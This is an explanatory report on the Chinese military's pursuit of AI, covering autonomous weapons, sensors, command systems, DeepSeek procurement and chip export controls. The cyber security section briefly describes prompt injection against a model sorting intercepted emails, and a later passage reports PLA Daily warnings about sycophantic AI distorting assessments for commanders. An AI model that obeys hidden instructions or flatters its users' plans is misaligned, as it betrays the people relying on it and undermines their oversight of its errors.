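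A walking robot needs a good deal of software to keep its balance, climb stairs and step around obstacles. This autonomy in movement does not mean the machine can recognize a soldier or decide to shoot. A robot dog that crosses rubble by itself may still have an operator who watches through its camera and controls any weapon it carries.

The PLA will probably use AI-enabled systems first for patrolling and scouting. Several PLA bases wanted security systems with cameras, drones and intrusion alarms. One procurement notice specified cameras that could detect a person or a small drone more than three kilometres away and a vehicle more than ten kilometres away. In these systems, the AI raises the alarm and guards decide how to respond. Most of the notices seemed to concern bases in mainland China, where communications are good and a mistake is less dangerous than in battle.

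The PLA has requested ground robots and displayed uncrewed ground vehicles in a parade. Neither the CSET work nor the American assessment's passages on ground weapons contains evidence that the PLA has robots in regular service that select and attack targets.

### Underwater vehicles and sensors

The PLA has requested AI that can detect objects underwater, which closely fits the aim of finding American submarines. Those submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they could do great damage to a fleet heading for Taiwan. A reliable way to find them would weaken one of the main American advantages without requiring China to build equally quiet submarines.

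Sonar operators listen for a submarine's sound, or send out a pulse and wait for an echo. Both are difficult because the sea is noisy and sound bends as it passes through water of different temperatures and salt content. The thermocline, the boundary between warm surface water and cold water below, can deflect sound and help a submarine hide beneath it.

Many of the PLA's requests look like ocean science. Its units wanted to record normal underwater noise, map salinity, and predict temperatures and thermoclines. One request was for a global system that would use satellite measurements of the height and temperature of the sea surface. With data on normal conditions, software can flag unusual sounds and estimate where sonar will work poorly. The same data is useful for fishing and weather forecasts, and Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a military or security purpose because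 the buyer was the PLA.

Other notices were for AI with a more obvious military use: recognizing submarines from sonar data, building three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and improving the homing of torpedoes. A sonar officer can still check what the detection software finds, and a commander can decide whether to attack. People have less chance to intervene with a homing torpedo, since it steers towards its target after launch. Better software would make it more accurate, but people would still choose when and where to fire.

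According to *China's AI Arsenal*, China has already deployed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, and eventually aims to track American submarines around the world. The sensor network is the most clearly deployed of the systems in this section, but its deployment does not show how well AI interprets the data.

Underwater vehicles are at an earlier stage, with the PLA still experimenting with several types. In early 2025, Chinese researchers claimed to have built the Feyi, a drone that a submarine can launch and recover and that can pass repeatedly between water and air. Its proposed missions include surveillance and strikes.

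Radio works so badly underwater that a commander may have to give a vehicle all its instructions before it leaves. This is no problem for a mapping trip. But an armed vehicle that hunts ships would either have to rise towards the surface to get permission to attack, which could expose it, or be authorized in advance to attack within set limits. Advance authorization would make it an autonomous weapon, even if an officer had approved the patrol area and type of target weeks earlier.

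### Systems directed at satellites

The American military relies on satellites to communicate, navigate and find targets, which Chinese planners see as a weakness. The PLA has sought algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits, identify their types and work out which way they are facing. It has also asked for software that would let satellites in low orbits observe others in higher ones.

These requests are harder to interpret than the naval ones because they are shorter and less detailed. "Algorithm" may mean AI or ordinary orbital calculations. The Chinese word for "target", *mubiao*, can also refer to any object a sensor is meant to detect, so a request for "target detection" could come from a team planning an attack or one trying to prevent collisions.

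Bresnick and colleagues also report work on small robots that could latch onto an enemy satellite and disable it. Such a robot can do this by turning the satellite the wrong way, which avoids the debris created by blowing it apart. When China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, the explosion left thousands of pieces of trackable debris, which can threaten Chinese satellites as well as foreign ones.

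China has tested much of the hardware for this, though in civilian or ambiguous roles. In 2022 the Shijian-21, a satellite with robotic arms, moved a dead Chinese navigation satellite into an orbit reserved for retired spacecraft. In 2024 three Shiyan-24C satellites practised close approaches, some to within a kilometre of one another. The Department of War sees such operations as signs of a likely ability to attack satellites in orbit. They could also be practice for repairing satellites or removing debris.

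AI could help a robot judge how a satellite is tumbling and choose a safe place to grip it. A ground controller can still select the satellite and order the approach, which leaves time for a person to intervene. The 2022 operation is not evidence that Shijian-21 relied on AI. China's established anti-satellite weapons, including missiles, jammers and ground-based lasers, do not need such a robot.

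### Exports

The best-known early Chinese export marketed as autonomous is the Blowfish A2, a small helicopter drone made by Ziyan. Gregory Allen's 2019 study for CNAS cited the company's claim that the drone could carry out reconnaissance and precision strikes autonomously. Customers could arm it with a machine gun or missiles. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese firms were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes.

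Ziyan's advertising for the Blowfish A2 did not make clear which steps the software performed alone. A drone can fly a route, keep its camera on a moving vehicle and aim a gun by itself, and a salesperson may call that an autonomous strike even if the customer picks the vehicle and presses the button. The advertising is good evidence that a Chinese company saw autonomy as a selling point in 2019, but weak evidence that it was selling a drone that chose its own targets.

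At Zhuhai in November 2024, Chinese companies showed many new drones, including the twin-engine Scorpion B, which has a reported range of 8,500 km. They also showed the CM-502X, a loitering munition, which can circle over an area before diving onto a target. Loitering munitions are natural candidates for autonomy because they may have to search for a target, but an operator can also watch the video and choose one. The Department of War's description of the CM-502X doesn't specify which method the weapon uses.

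China also exports parts, and its companies have continued to supply Russia with microelectronics and small jet engines for military drones, according to the same assessment, although Beijing has stopped short of sending Russia lethal aid for the war in Ukraine. A drone's level of autonomy is even harder to trace to China when China supplies only parts, because the Russian manufacturer decides what software to install, and the same processor can run a video link to a pilot or a program that recognizes tanks.

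## How would AI be used to disrupt an opponent's command and decisions?

PLA writers describe modern war as a contest between systems. They use "system" to mean everything that lets a force fight as a whole, including its sensors, weapons, headquarters, supplies and the networks that join them. According to *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), the PLA expects to win by paralysing the enemy's system while keeping its own running, so that the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" even if many of its ships and aircraft survive.

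System destruction warfare is older than the PLA's interest in AI. Chinese officers developed the idea while watching two decades of American operations after the Cold War, and by 2018 it had appeared in hundreds of articles and dozens of military textbooks. *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow 2026) describes a newer version in which big data and AI help the PLA assess an enemy's system and choose targets within it.

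### Paralysis instead of attrition

Engstrom found four kinds of target in PLA writings. The first is the flow of information, such as the data links between a radar and a missile battery. The second is essential functions, including command and reconnaissance, and the third is the physical sites that perform them. The fourth is timing, since a moving target's location may be useless to a ship that receives it ten minutes late, even if all the equipment still works.

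According to *Emulating China’s Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), a training article from the US Army's TRADOC, the PLA would target headquarters and command posts first, then advanced weapons, then support units, and finally morale.

A hypothetical example shows why an attacker might target data links instead of weapons. Suppose ten missile batteries get all their targeting data through two relay stations, and each attack has a 0.8 chance of success. The chance of disabling all ten batteries is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while the chance of disabling both relays and leaving the batteries without data is 0.8², or 64%. If the defender adds two spare relays, the chance of cutting off the data falls to 0.8⁴, or 41%. It falls much further if the batteries have their own radars or the attacker doesn't know about the spares.

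Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, read PLA articles on AI from 2019 and 2020 and concluded that AI extends this older strategy. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he divides the strategy into two steps. The PLA first tries to crash the enemy's information networks, then uses long-range weapons against units that can no longer help one another. Dahm argues that American analysts pay most attention to the second step and to the drones that might carry it out. Chinese writers were more interested in using AI for the first step, and if that step worked well enough, the second might hardly be necessary.

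Dahm was describing a debate among officers, and Engstrom warned that many of the capabilities in his study were aspirations. Wuthnow thinks the PLA is now better placed to carry out the concept, but he also says it micromanages from the centre and makes unit decisions by consensus, which is poorly suited to a force that hopes to win by acting faster.

### From finding a signal to judging the damage

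The PLA would have to find the two relays before it could attack them. Satellites, aircraft and ground stations collect far more signals and images than people can examine, so AI is useful for sorting them. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from journals with PLA links, including studies on detecting radar jamming, working out what an enemy radar is doing and predicting whether an approaching drone is there to scout, attack or act as a decoy.

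The next job is fusion, combining reports from different sensors into one picture. If an aircraft photographs a truck with a mast and a satellite picks up a transmission from the same valley, software has to determine whether the transmission came from the truck. PLA researchers want AI to do this because intelligence systems for land, sea, air and space often work separately, and commanders don't see the whole battlefield.

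The attacker then has to work out which links matter. A relay that carries little traffic may still be the only connection to a headquarters, and a busy one may be unimportant if its traffic can take another route. Dahm reasons that military networks are so large and will change so quickly that only AI could analyse them in real time.

The choice of attack depends on what the attacker wants to happen afterwards:

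- Jamming works at once, but the link may recover when the jammer stops or moves away.
- A cyber attack can leave the equipment intact, but it usually needs access that the attacker has prepared in advance, and the defender may have closed it.
- A missile strike does lasting damage and is impossible to hide.
- Deception leaves the network running and feeds it false information, which can be worth more than silence if the defender believes it.

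Two officers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, responsible for operations around Taiwan, have proposed automating much of this choice. Wang and colleagues quote their scheme, in which headquarters would issue a live list of targets instead of deciding in advance which unit strikes what. Software would then compare the available weapons and assign the tasks, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers.

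Finally, the attacker has to assess whether the attack worked. A relay that stops transmitting may have been destroyed, or its crew may have switched it off and moved to a buried cable. An attacker who guesses wrong may send ships within range of ten working batteries.

Early mistakes in this chain are dangerous because the later steps treat them as facts. If the software mistakes a decoy for a relay, the fused picture shows a relay, the planning program assigns a missile to it, and the silence after the explosion looks like evidence that the relay was destroyed. Even if each of the five steps is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

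A November 2026 article in PLA Daily said that AI had made the battlefield more transparent but had not removed uncertainty from command, only embedded it in a less visible form in every link of the chain. Opponents can deliberately add to that uncertainty. Chang Chih-wei, writing in a Taiwanese navy journal, recommends that Taiwan's navy use decoys and polluted data to defeat the PLA's AI.

Wang and colleagues judge that AI suits the early steps, such as identifying and classifying targets, better than the later ones. Choosing and carrying out an action in a confused battle requires an understanding of cause and effect that they thought the models of late 2025 lacked. AI has improved a great deal since then, so their judgement may be out of date. But even a better model would still have trouble telling whether a silent relay had been destroyed or just switched off if the sensors had not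 collected the necessary evidence.

### The "command brain"

PLA interest in AI for commanders grew after March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. According to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, PLA strategists took the match as evidence that AI could help plan operations and make command decisions. Go requires long-term strategy, and many people had expected human intuition to remain superior for longer. But war is much less orderly than Go, in which both players see the whole board, neither can break the rules, and a program can practise against itself millions of times.

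The other argument for AI in command was speed. PLA Daily (2021) published estimates that observing a target, deciding and acting took about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. For drones over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, the delay had almost disappeared. The article concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience had become too slow. The comparison is loose, because a drone crew shooting at a vehicle makes a much simpler decision than a headquarters planning an air campaign.

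According to Iida, some PLA writers expect a "command brain" that would work as an extension of the officer's own mind, whereas today's command computers are external tools that collect and pass on information. Li Minghai of the National Defense University went further. He imagined a "cloud brain" that connects scattered units and repairs its own network after a cyber attack, and eventually neural networks that make strategic decisions without people.

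Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science wanted AI to direct fast-moving fights such as air defence, but they were more cautious about larger decisions. At the campaign level, they would give AI part of the authority for tasks such as selecting targets and allocating resources, but leave people in charge of when to start and stop fighting and of any weapon that could cause mass casualties.

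Nouwens (2025) calls the command brain a "battle brain" in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research. She finds that PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command as the next big development after uncrewed weapons, but think it is still a long way off. The obstacles they see include unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data.

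According to Nouwens, better simulators would train troops who have never fought and generate data from which a command brain could learn. But the AI could also learn the simulator's assumptions, including any that are wrong. If the programmers assume that Taiwanese units surrender once they lose contact with headquarters, for example, the AI will learn that cutting communications wins the war.

Official PLA writing continues to say that people will make the decisions. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily for articles that explicitly give the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI grew somewhat more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. Lim counted keywords and phrases, and he treats the result as a record of what the PLA is willing to print,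 not of what officers believe or how their systems work.

A commander who has the final say can also be badly advised. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports the newspaper's concern that such a model could distort an assessment to support a plan the commander had already chosen. For example, an officer who expects a relay to be dead might get a report confirming it even if it still works. The officer's approval would then no longer be much of a check on the model's errors.

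### Language models for planning and simulation

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read reports, answer questions and draft plans, so they are easier to use in a headquarters than AlphaGo, which could only play Go. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work, including early warning and decision support.

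In 2025, PLA researchers came to favour models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which need less computing power than many rivals and run on Chinese chips. A unit could therefore use them locally when jamming cuts its connection to a data centre. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models, a small number on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

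The same researchers reported problems. Specialists at an army artillery and air defence academy considered DeepSeek's large R1 model too big for small autonomous vehicles. V3 suited these vehicles better but reasoned less well and sometimes gave unstable or high-risk advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. In other evaluations, response times varied and results were hard to reproduce on a poor network. Many of the tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

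In May 2025, a team at Xi'an Technological University said that DeepSeek could generate 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human commanders 48 hours, according to DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025). The comparison holds only if commanders can write a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break. The figure also doesn't show how many of the scenarios are realistic, or different enough from one another to be worth studying.

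A more informative test came from the National University of Defense Technology in March 2026. Its researchers had built a kind of digital chief of staff, which combines language models with battlefield data and identifies what the commander doesn't yet know. They compared it with five military experts, who averaged 12 years' service, in a simulated amphibious landing. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian report based on the South China Morning Post, the command team worked 43% faster with the system, which recalled key information with more than 90% accuracy despite jamming. The system also detected that information on the enemy's reserves was missing and recommended sending scouts to find them.

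That is a sensible use of AI because it draws attention to uncertainty instead of hiding it. But the test was narrow, with five experts and one type of battle, and the designers chose the conditions. The system also worked poorly when a commander was new and it had no record of past decisions to learn from. CW Pakistan reports that, according to the research paper, the team has built the tool into a command platform that can support a battalion, but this doesn't show that battalions rely on it.

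The PLA kept looking for such tools in 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives on Chinese military purchasing records. In January the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. In a July notice, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise attacks, and asked for help with "intelligent penetration". This resembles the first step of Dahm's strategy, breaking into the enemy's networks, but the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

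### The "cognitive domain"

PLA writers also want to affect what people on the other side believe. They call this field of conflict the cognitive domain, which covers both commanders' judgement and the morale of a whole population. PLA Daily (2020) claimed that whoever controls an opponent's cognitive domain can win without fighting, a phrase that goes back to the ancient strategist Sunzi.

The proposals in Iida's review vary widely. Li Yi wrote about guiding public opinion and using cultural communication to weaken an enemy's will to resist. Dong Jianmin wanted to analyse enemy commanders' decisions in real time and ultimately control their thinking, which is closer to science fiction. A more ordinary operation would feed false tracks into a commander's radar picture so that the fleet sails the wrong way. An operation against a population might use a fake video of a president announcing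 surrender. AI makes such material cheaper to produce and easier to adapt to different audiences, and the procurement notices CSET studied included requests for systems to make deepfakes.

Li and Dong were describing ambitions for future wars, not reporting results. Even a count of a deepfake's viewers would not show whether anyone believed it or acted differently as a result. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not, which would be hard to do with a wartime surrender video. Deceiving a commander is easier to check, at least in an exercise, because observers can see whether the fleet changes course.

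### When blinding looks like a nuclear attack

The networks a military uses for conventional war may also serve its nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches, so they can help defend a ship against a conventional missile and also warn Washington of a nuclear one. Some military communications satellites carry both ordinary battlefield traffic and messages for nuclear forces.

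Suppose the PLA disables several of these satellites to protect an invasion fleet. Chinese planners may see this as a limited attack on conventional targeting, but American leaders would lose part of their ability to detect a nuclear launch, as they would expect to happen just before a nuclear attack. They would have little time to decide whether one was coming. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the US government said it might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

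China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American attack on the network that supports the conventional missiles could make Beijing fear that its nuclear missiles were also at risk.

AI could add to the danger even if no machine has any authority over nuclear weapons. Software that ranks targets by how much an enemy force depends on them would put a satellite shared by conventional and nuclear forces near the top, because so much traffic passes through it. The software would have no basis for excluding links that also serve nuclear forces unless its designers had correctly identified them, and that information is secret. Nouwens adds that AI-enabled command would probably raise the risk of escalation because outsiders would not understand how the PLA had reached a decision or what data it had used.

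Some people in the PLA have recognized part of this problem. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) imagined an automated war in which AI quickly locks on to targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers. With less time to respond, each side would be more tempted to strike first, and strategic stability would weaken. But Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation in the more recent PLA literature they reviewed, although Western writers discuss it routinely.

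In 2020, the Chinese scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong were more optimistic, arguing that AI would strengthen great powers' conventional forces without affecting the stability that comes from nuclear deterrence. They may be right that AI leaves both countries able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a government that is sure it can retaliate could still misread the loss of its satellites.

In 2024 the Chinese and American presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That guards against an accidental launch by AI, but leaders who had just lost their warning satellites could still launch by mistake.

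## What holds the Chinese military back in using AI?

In the early 2020s, many writers on military AI in China thought the PLA was behind the American armed forces, and they gave reasons why. Bresnick (2024) collected these reasons in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET report based on 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. He concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles.

PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59 articles, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. The authors were writing for Chinese colleagues, so they probably weren't trying to mislead foreigners. But some had no access to secret work, and those who did could not publish it. The articles therefore record what these specialists believed before 2023, and the PLA's technology may have been better or worse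 than they thought.

Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness. For example, he took a call for better sensors as evidence that the existing ones were inadequate. This is reasonable, but it may exaggerate the problems, because engineers also recommend improvements to things that work. Some authors also had an interest in reporting problems. One of the most detailed criticisms of Chinese sensors came from the vice chairman of a sensor industry association, who wanted the government to fund sensor companies.

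Bresnick didn't report how many articles raised each obstacle, so his study can't show which one most worried the articles' authors. He lists 20 examples of concerns about trust, and eight are about explainability, meaning whether people can understand why a system gave a particular answer.

### The obstacles then and now

**Data.** AI systems learn from examples, and the authors thought the PLA had too few good ones. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Others said the PLA kept such poor track of its data that units and suppliers didn't know what was available.

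The lack of combat data was harder to fix. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than battle. Even a war might not produce reliable data, because the enemy would use deception, and nobody could be sure that a label such as "tank destroyed" was correct.

Language models have since eased part of the shortage of military training data. They are already trained on general text, so a headquarters can use one to translate documents without first collecting thousands of military examples. But general text doesn't teach a model how an American submarine sounds or how a jammer behaves in war.

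Chinese companies made many kinds of sensor, but the authors thought their quality was well below that of the best foreign products. They were particularly unhappy with underwater sensors and with the difficulty of telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. Some proposed using large numbers of sensors to make up for poor quality. Probasco and colleagues reported that China has since deployed more advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, but public sources don't show how well they work against a submarine that is trying to hide.

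**Communications.** Drones produce a lot of video, and the authors doubted that PLA data links could carry it fast enough, especially under jamming. In 2024 the PLA broke up its Strategic Support Force, which had covered space, cyber and electronic warfare, and created a separate Information Support Force to run its networks. Smaller AI models may help more. A drone that can interpret its own video can send "two trucks heading north" instead of the footage. In *Red Lines*, a June report for CNAS, Remler (2026) thinks compressed versions of Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models could plausibly run on hardware at field headquarters, though weapons still lack the computers to run large models. Underwater links remain as limited as they were because the problem is physical.

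**Cyber security.** The authors feared that an enemy could corrupt training data or alter an algorithm without anyone noticing. Language models have added the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. If a model sorts intercepted emails, for example, an attacker could write one that instructs it to send its files elsewhere. Remler cites US government tests from 2025 in which software agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Newer models may resist better, but PLA units were asking for DeepSeek's models that year, so this obstacle may have grown.

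The authors complained that the PLA had too few shared standards for data, algorithms and uncrewed vehicles. A swarm with drones from three manufacturers, for example, works only if all of them use the same message formats. There is little public evidence of progress, and the need has grown because the PLA now buys AI from many private firms as well as the large state ones.

Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and engineers who have tested a drone alone must test it again as part of a swarm. China reportedly lacked agreed methods for either kind of testing. PLA researchers have since published evaluations of language models for military tasks, some of them unfavourable, but most were small and used simulations.

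**Trust.** The authors called AI "weak", meaning that it was good at narrow tasks with clear rules but couldn't reason independently. This part of the study is the most outdated, because by 2026 Chinese models could write software and carry out tasks with many steps. But their answers are still hard to explain or predict, and in 2026 PLA Daily was warning officers about models that flatter their users. Many of the authors also feared that unreliable systems could start or widen a war, but they still wanted the PLA to develop military AI.

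### Computing power

Few of the articles said much about chips, because nearly all appeared before October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.

Training a leading AI model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, while running a finished model for a few hundred staff officers takes far fewer. A chip shortage can hurt the PLA directly when its own laboratories can't run or adapt a model. It can also hurt the PLA indirectly, because the PLA mostly gets its language models from Chinese companies, and a shortage can leave them with worse models to offer.

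The October 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 chip. Nvidia then sold China a modified version, the A800, until Washington restricted that too a year later. In January 2026 the Trump administration began allowing some sales of the more powerful H200, but not to military users or to institutions on the US trade blacklist. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, Beijing itself stopped Chinese AI companies from buying H200s, partly to protect China's chip industry.

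PLA units kept seeking American chips despite US export controls. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them named particular chips, most often the A100, which appeared in 177, though some of those may predate the ban on its export. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run a password-cracking program. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a computing cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, concluded that the controls had raised costs and caused some tenders to fail but had not cut off the supply.

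*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. But many other requests required Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick, who wrote the paper, could not tell how much the PLA used American chips overall.

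Universities that work with the armed forces are another route to advanced chips. Bloomberg found at least seven trying to get Nvidia H200s, and later reports showed that one succeeded. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (more than $120,000), according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reported that the university's cybersecurity school had bought two more in September. The university has been on the American blacklist since 2001, and bought the chips from a Chinese supplier, not from Nvidia.

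In January the cybersecurity school also signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, about half the price of buying two H200s.

C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counted at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million in total. These are small numbers, and an Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that China's armed forces would not depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". But a laboratory doesn't need thousands of chips to be useful to the PLA. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said a server with eight chips could adapt a leading Chinese model for cyber operations or work on autonomous weapons.

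### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could often rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had said in guidance that selling computing time was not an export, because no chip changes hands. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule restricting remote access as a significant change of policy. It adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because BIS thought existing law was insufficient, so the rule could be challenged in court.

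Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit is equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them to give such a company access above the limit. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, so in December it was too early to judge the results.

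The limit is far too high to affect a university that rents eight chips, or even the 24 that another Northwestern Polytechnical institute rented in April. A rule about overseas data centres doesn't help either if the rented chips are already in China. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had signed a contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time on restricted chips that a Chinese company kept in a domestic data centre. Other American rules do cover small users. For example, the January licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires buyers of newly licensed chips to keep barred institutions from using them remotely. But American officials have trouble checking who sends work to a server inside China.

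The new rule is more likely to affect the PLA through the companies that train large models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing DeepSeek or Alibaba would eventually slow the PLA, since it uses their models. That seems right for future models, but the PLA can keep using the ones it has already downloaded.

Chinese chips could fill part of the gap. Huawei designs the main alternatives, and Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, reportedly uses them for training. Nvidia's spokesperson said China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", but Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, so it had a reason to play down the military value of its products. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that military laboratories ask for Nvidia chips because they are better and because Huawei's are in short supply.

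The PLA can probably get enough domestic chips to run existing models in its headquarters, since the government can give it priority. The chip shortage matters more for training the next generation of models, which takes many more chips.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Remler estimates in his CNAS report that China's advanced AI systems were three to 12 months behind the best American ones over the two years to mid-2026. That gap is small given the difference in computing power. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity if it exported no advanced chips.

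Remler's main explanation is what he calls adversarial distillation, in which a developer sends huge numbers of questions to a rival's stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported such copying, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have been accused of it. The accusers compete with these companies, and it is hard to establish how much of a model's ability came from copying and how much from its developers' own work. Chinese engineers have also become good at getting more out of limited hardware. Even so, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening.

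The gap between Chinese and American models may matter less to the PLA than whether a model is good enough for the job. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, the leading Chinese models of early 2026 solved about 50% of the problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 55%. All of these models are now old. Remler judged that the Chinese ones were already good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, but not for wider military use. A model that works well in an office may fail when sensors are damaged and radios are jammed. It also has to work with old military software, and commanders have to decide how far to trust it and who is responsible for its mistakes. Remler regards these as engineering and bureaucratic problems that the PLA could solve with time.

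### Purges and distrust

Some of the bureaucratic problems are political. In June 2024 the Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, for bribery. Li had run the department that buys the PLA's weapons. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Three months later the Defence Ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general. Xi was still calling for a deeper anti-corruption campaign in the armed forces in July 2026.

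Corruption could damage AI projects because a company that wins a contract with a bribe may deliver software that doesn't work, and the officers who took the money have a reason to report that it does. Anti-corruption purges could also slow these projects, since an officer who fears investigation may prefer a familiar state supplier to an unknown start-up. No public study has measured either effect.

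Nouwens suggests that if corruption continues at the top of the PLA, its leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. For example, software could compare a general's reports with satellite images, fuel use and radio traffic, and show leaders in Beijing that a brigade reported as ready had not moved for a month.

But the same distrust is a reason not to let machines make decisions. One disloyal engineer or foreign hacker might affect every unit that uses the software. The Party, which insists on controlling the military, would also find it hard to punish a program for disobedience. Nouwens lists political risk among the obstacles to AI-enabled command, along with bias and a shortage of talent.

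The leadership could use AI to monitor and advise officers while keeping important decisions in Beijing. That would fit the PLA's centralized habits, but it would give up much of the speed that made AI attractive, and units would struggle if jamming cut them off from headquarters. There is no public evidence that Xi has settled on this arrangement.

### Fast experiments or slogans?

Analysts disagree about how to interpret this evidence. McFaul and Bresnick are confident that the PLA is adopting military AI quickly. On this view, the small, cheap trials described in the procurement notices are a strength, because even a few successes give the PLA useful tools and show it which suppliers can deliver.

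Others think China's equipment in service falls far short of its slogans. Nouwens expects AI-enabled command to take a long time and adds that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. The Department of War's doubts about the AI on show at Zhuhai support the cautious view, as does Zhang Junshe's remark that intelligentization had only just begun.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. McFaul and Bresnick count what the PLA is trying to buy, while the sceptics ask what a brigade could use in a war. The PLA could adopt software for translation and intelligence analysis quickly but still be slow to field swarms or a "command brain". This is the best reading of the public evidence, which includes plenty about requests and contracts but little about working systems.

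Future procurement notices would help to settle the dispute. If the trials are succeeding, the same units should place larger orders and then pay for maintenance and operator training, and other units should start buying the same product. If most notices in 2028 are still for new three-month trials, the sceptics will look right. Exercises would also help, provided the opposing side could jam the radios and use decoys without following a script, and the PLA published the failures.

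Nouwens proposes watching for civilian AI systems in China that make complex decisions, because their success would indicate how soon the PLA might have something similar. Civilian systems are easier to observe than military exercises, but a system that manages a port or power grid doesn't usually face an enemy trying to deceive it.

Outsiders may find it harder to get the documents they need. When AFP reported on Northwestern Polytechnical's four H200s in November 2026, both purchase notices had already disappeared from public view, as had the notices CSET studied.

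## Who in China argues for limits on military AI, and on what grounds?

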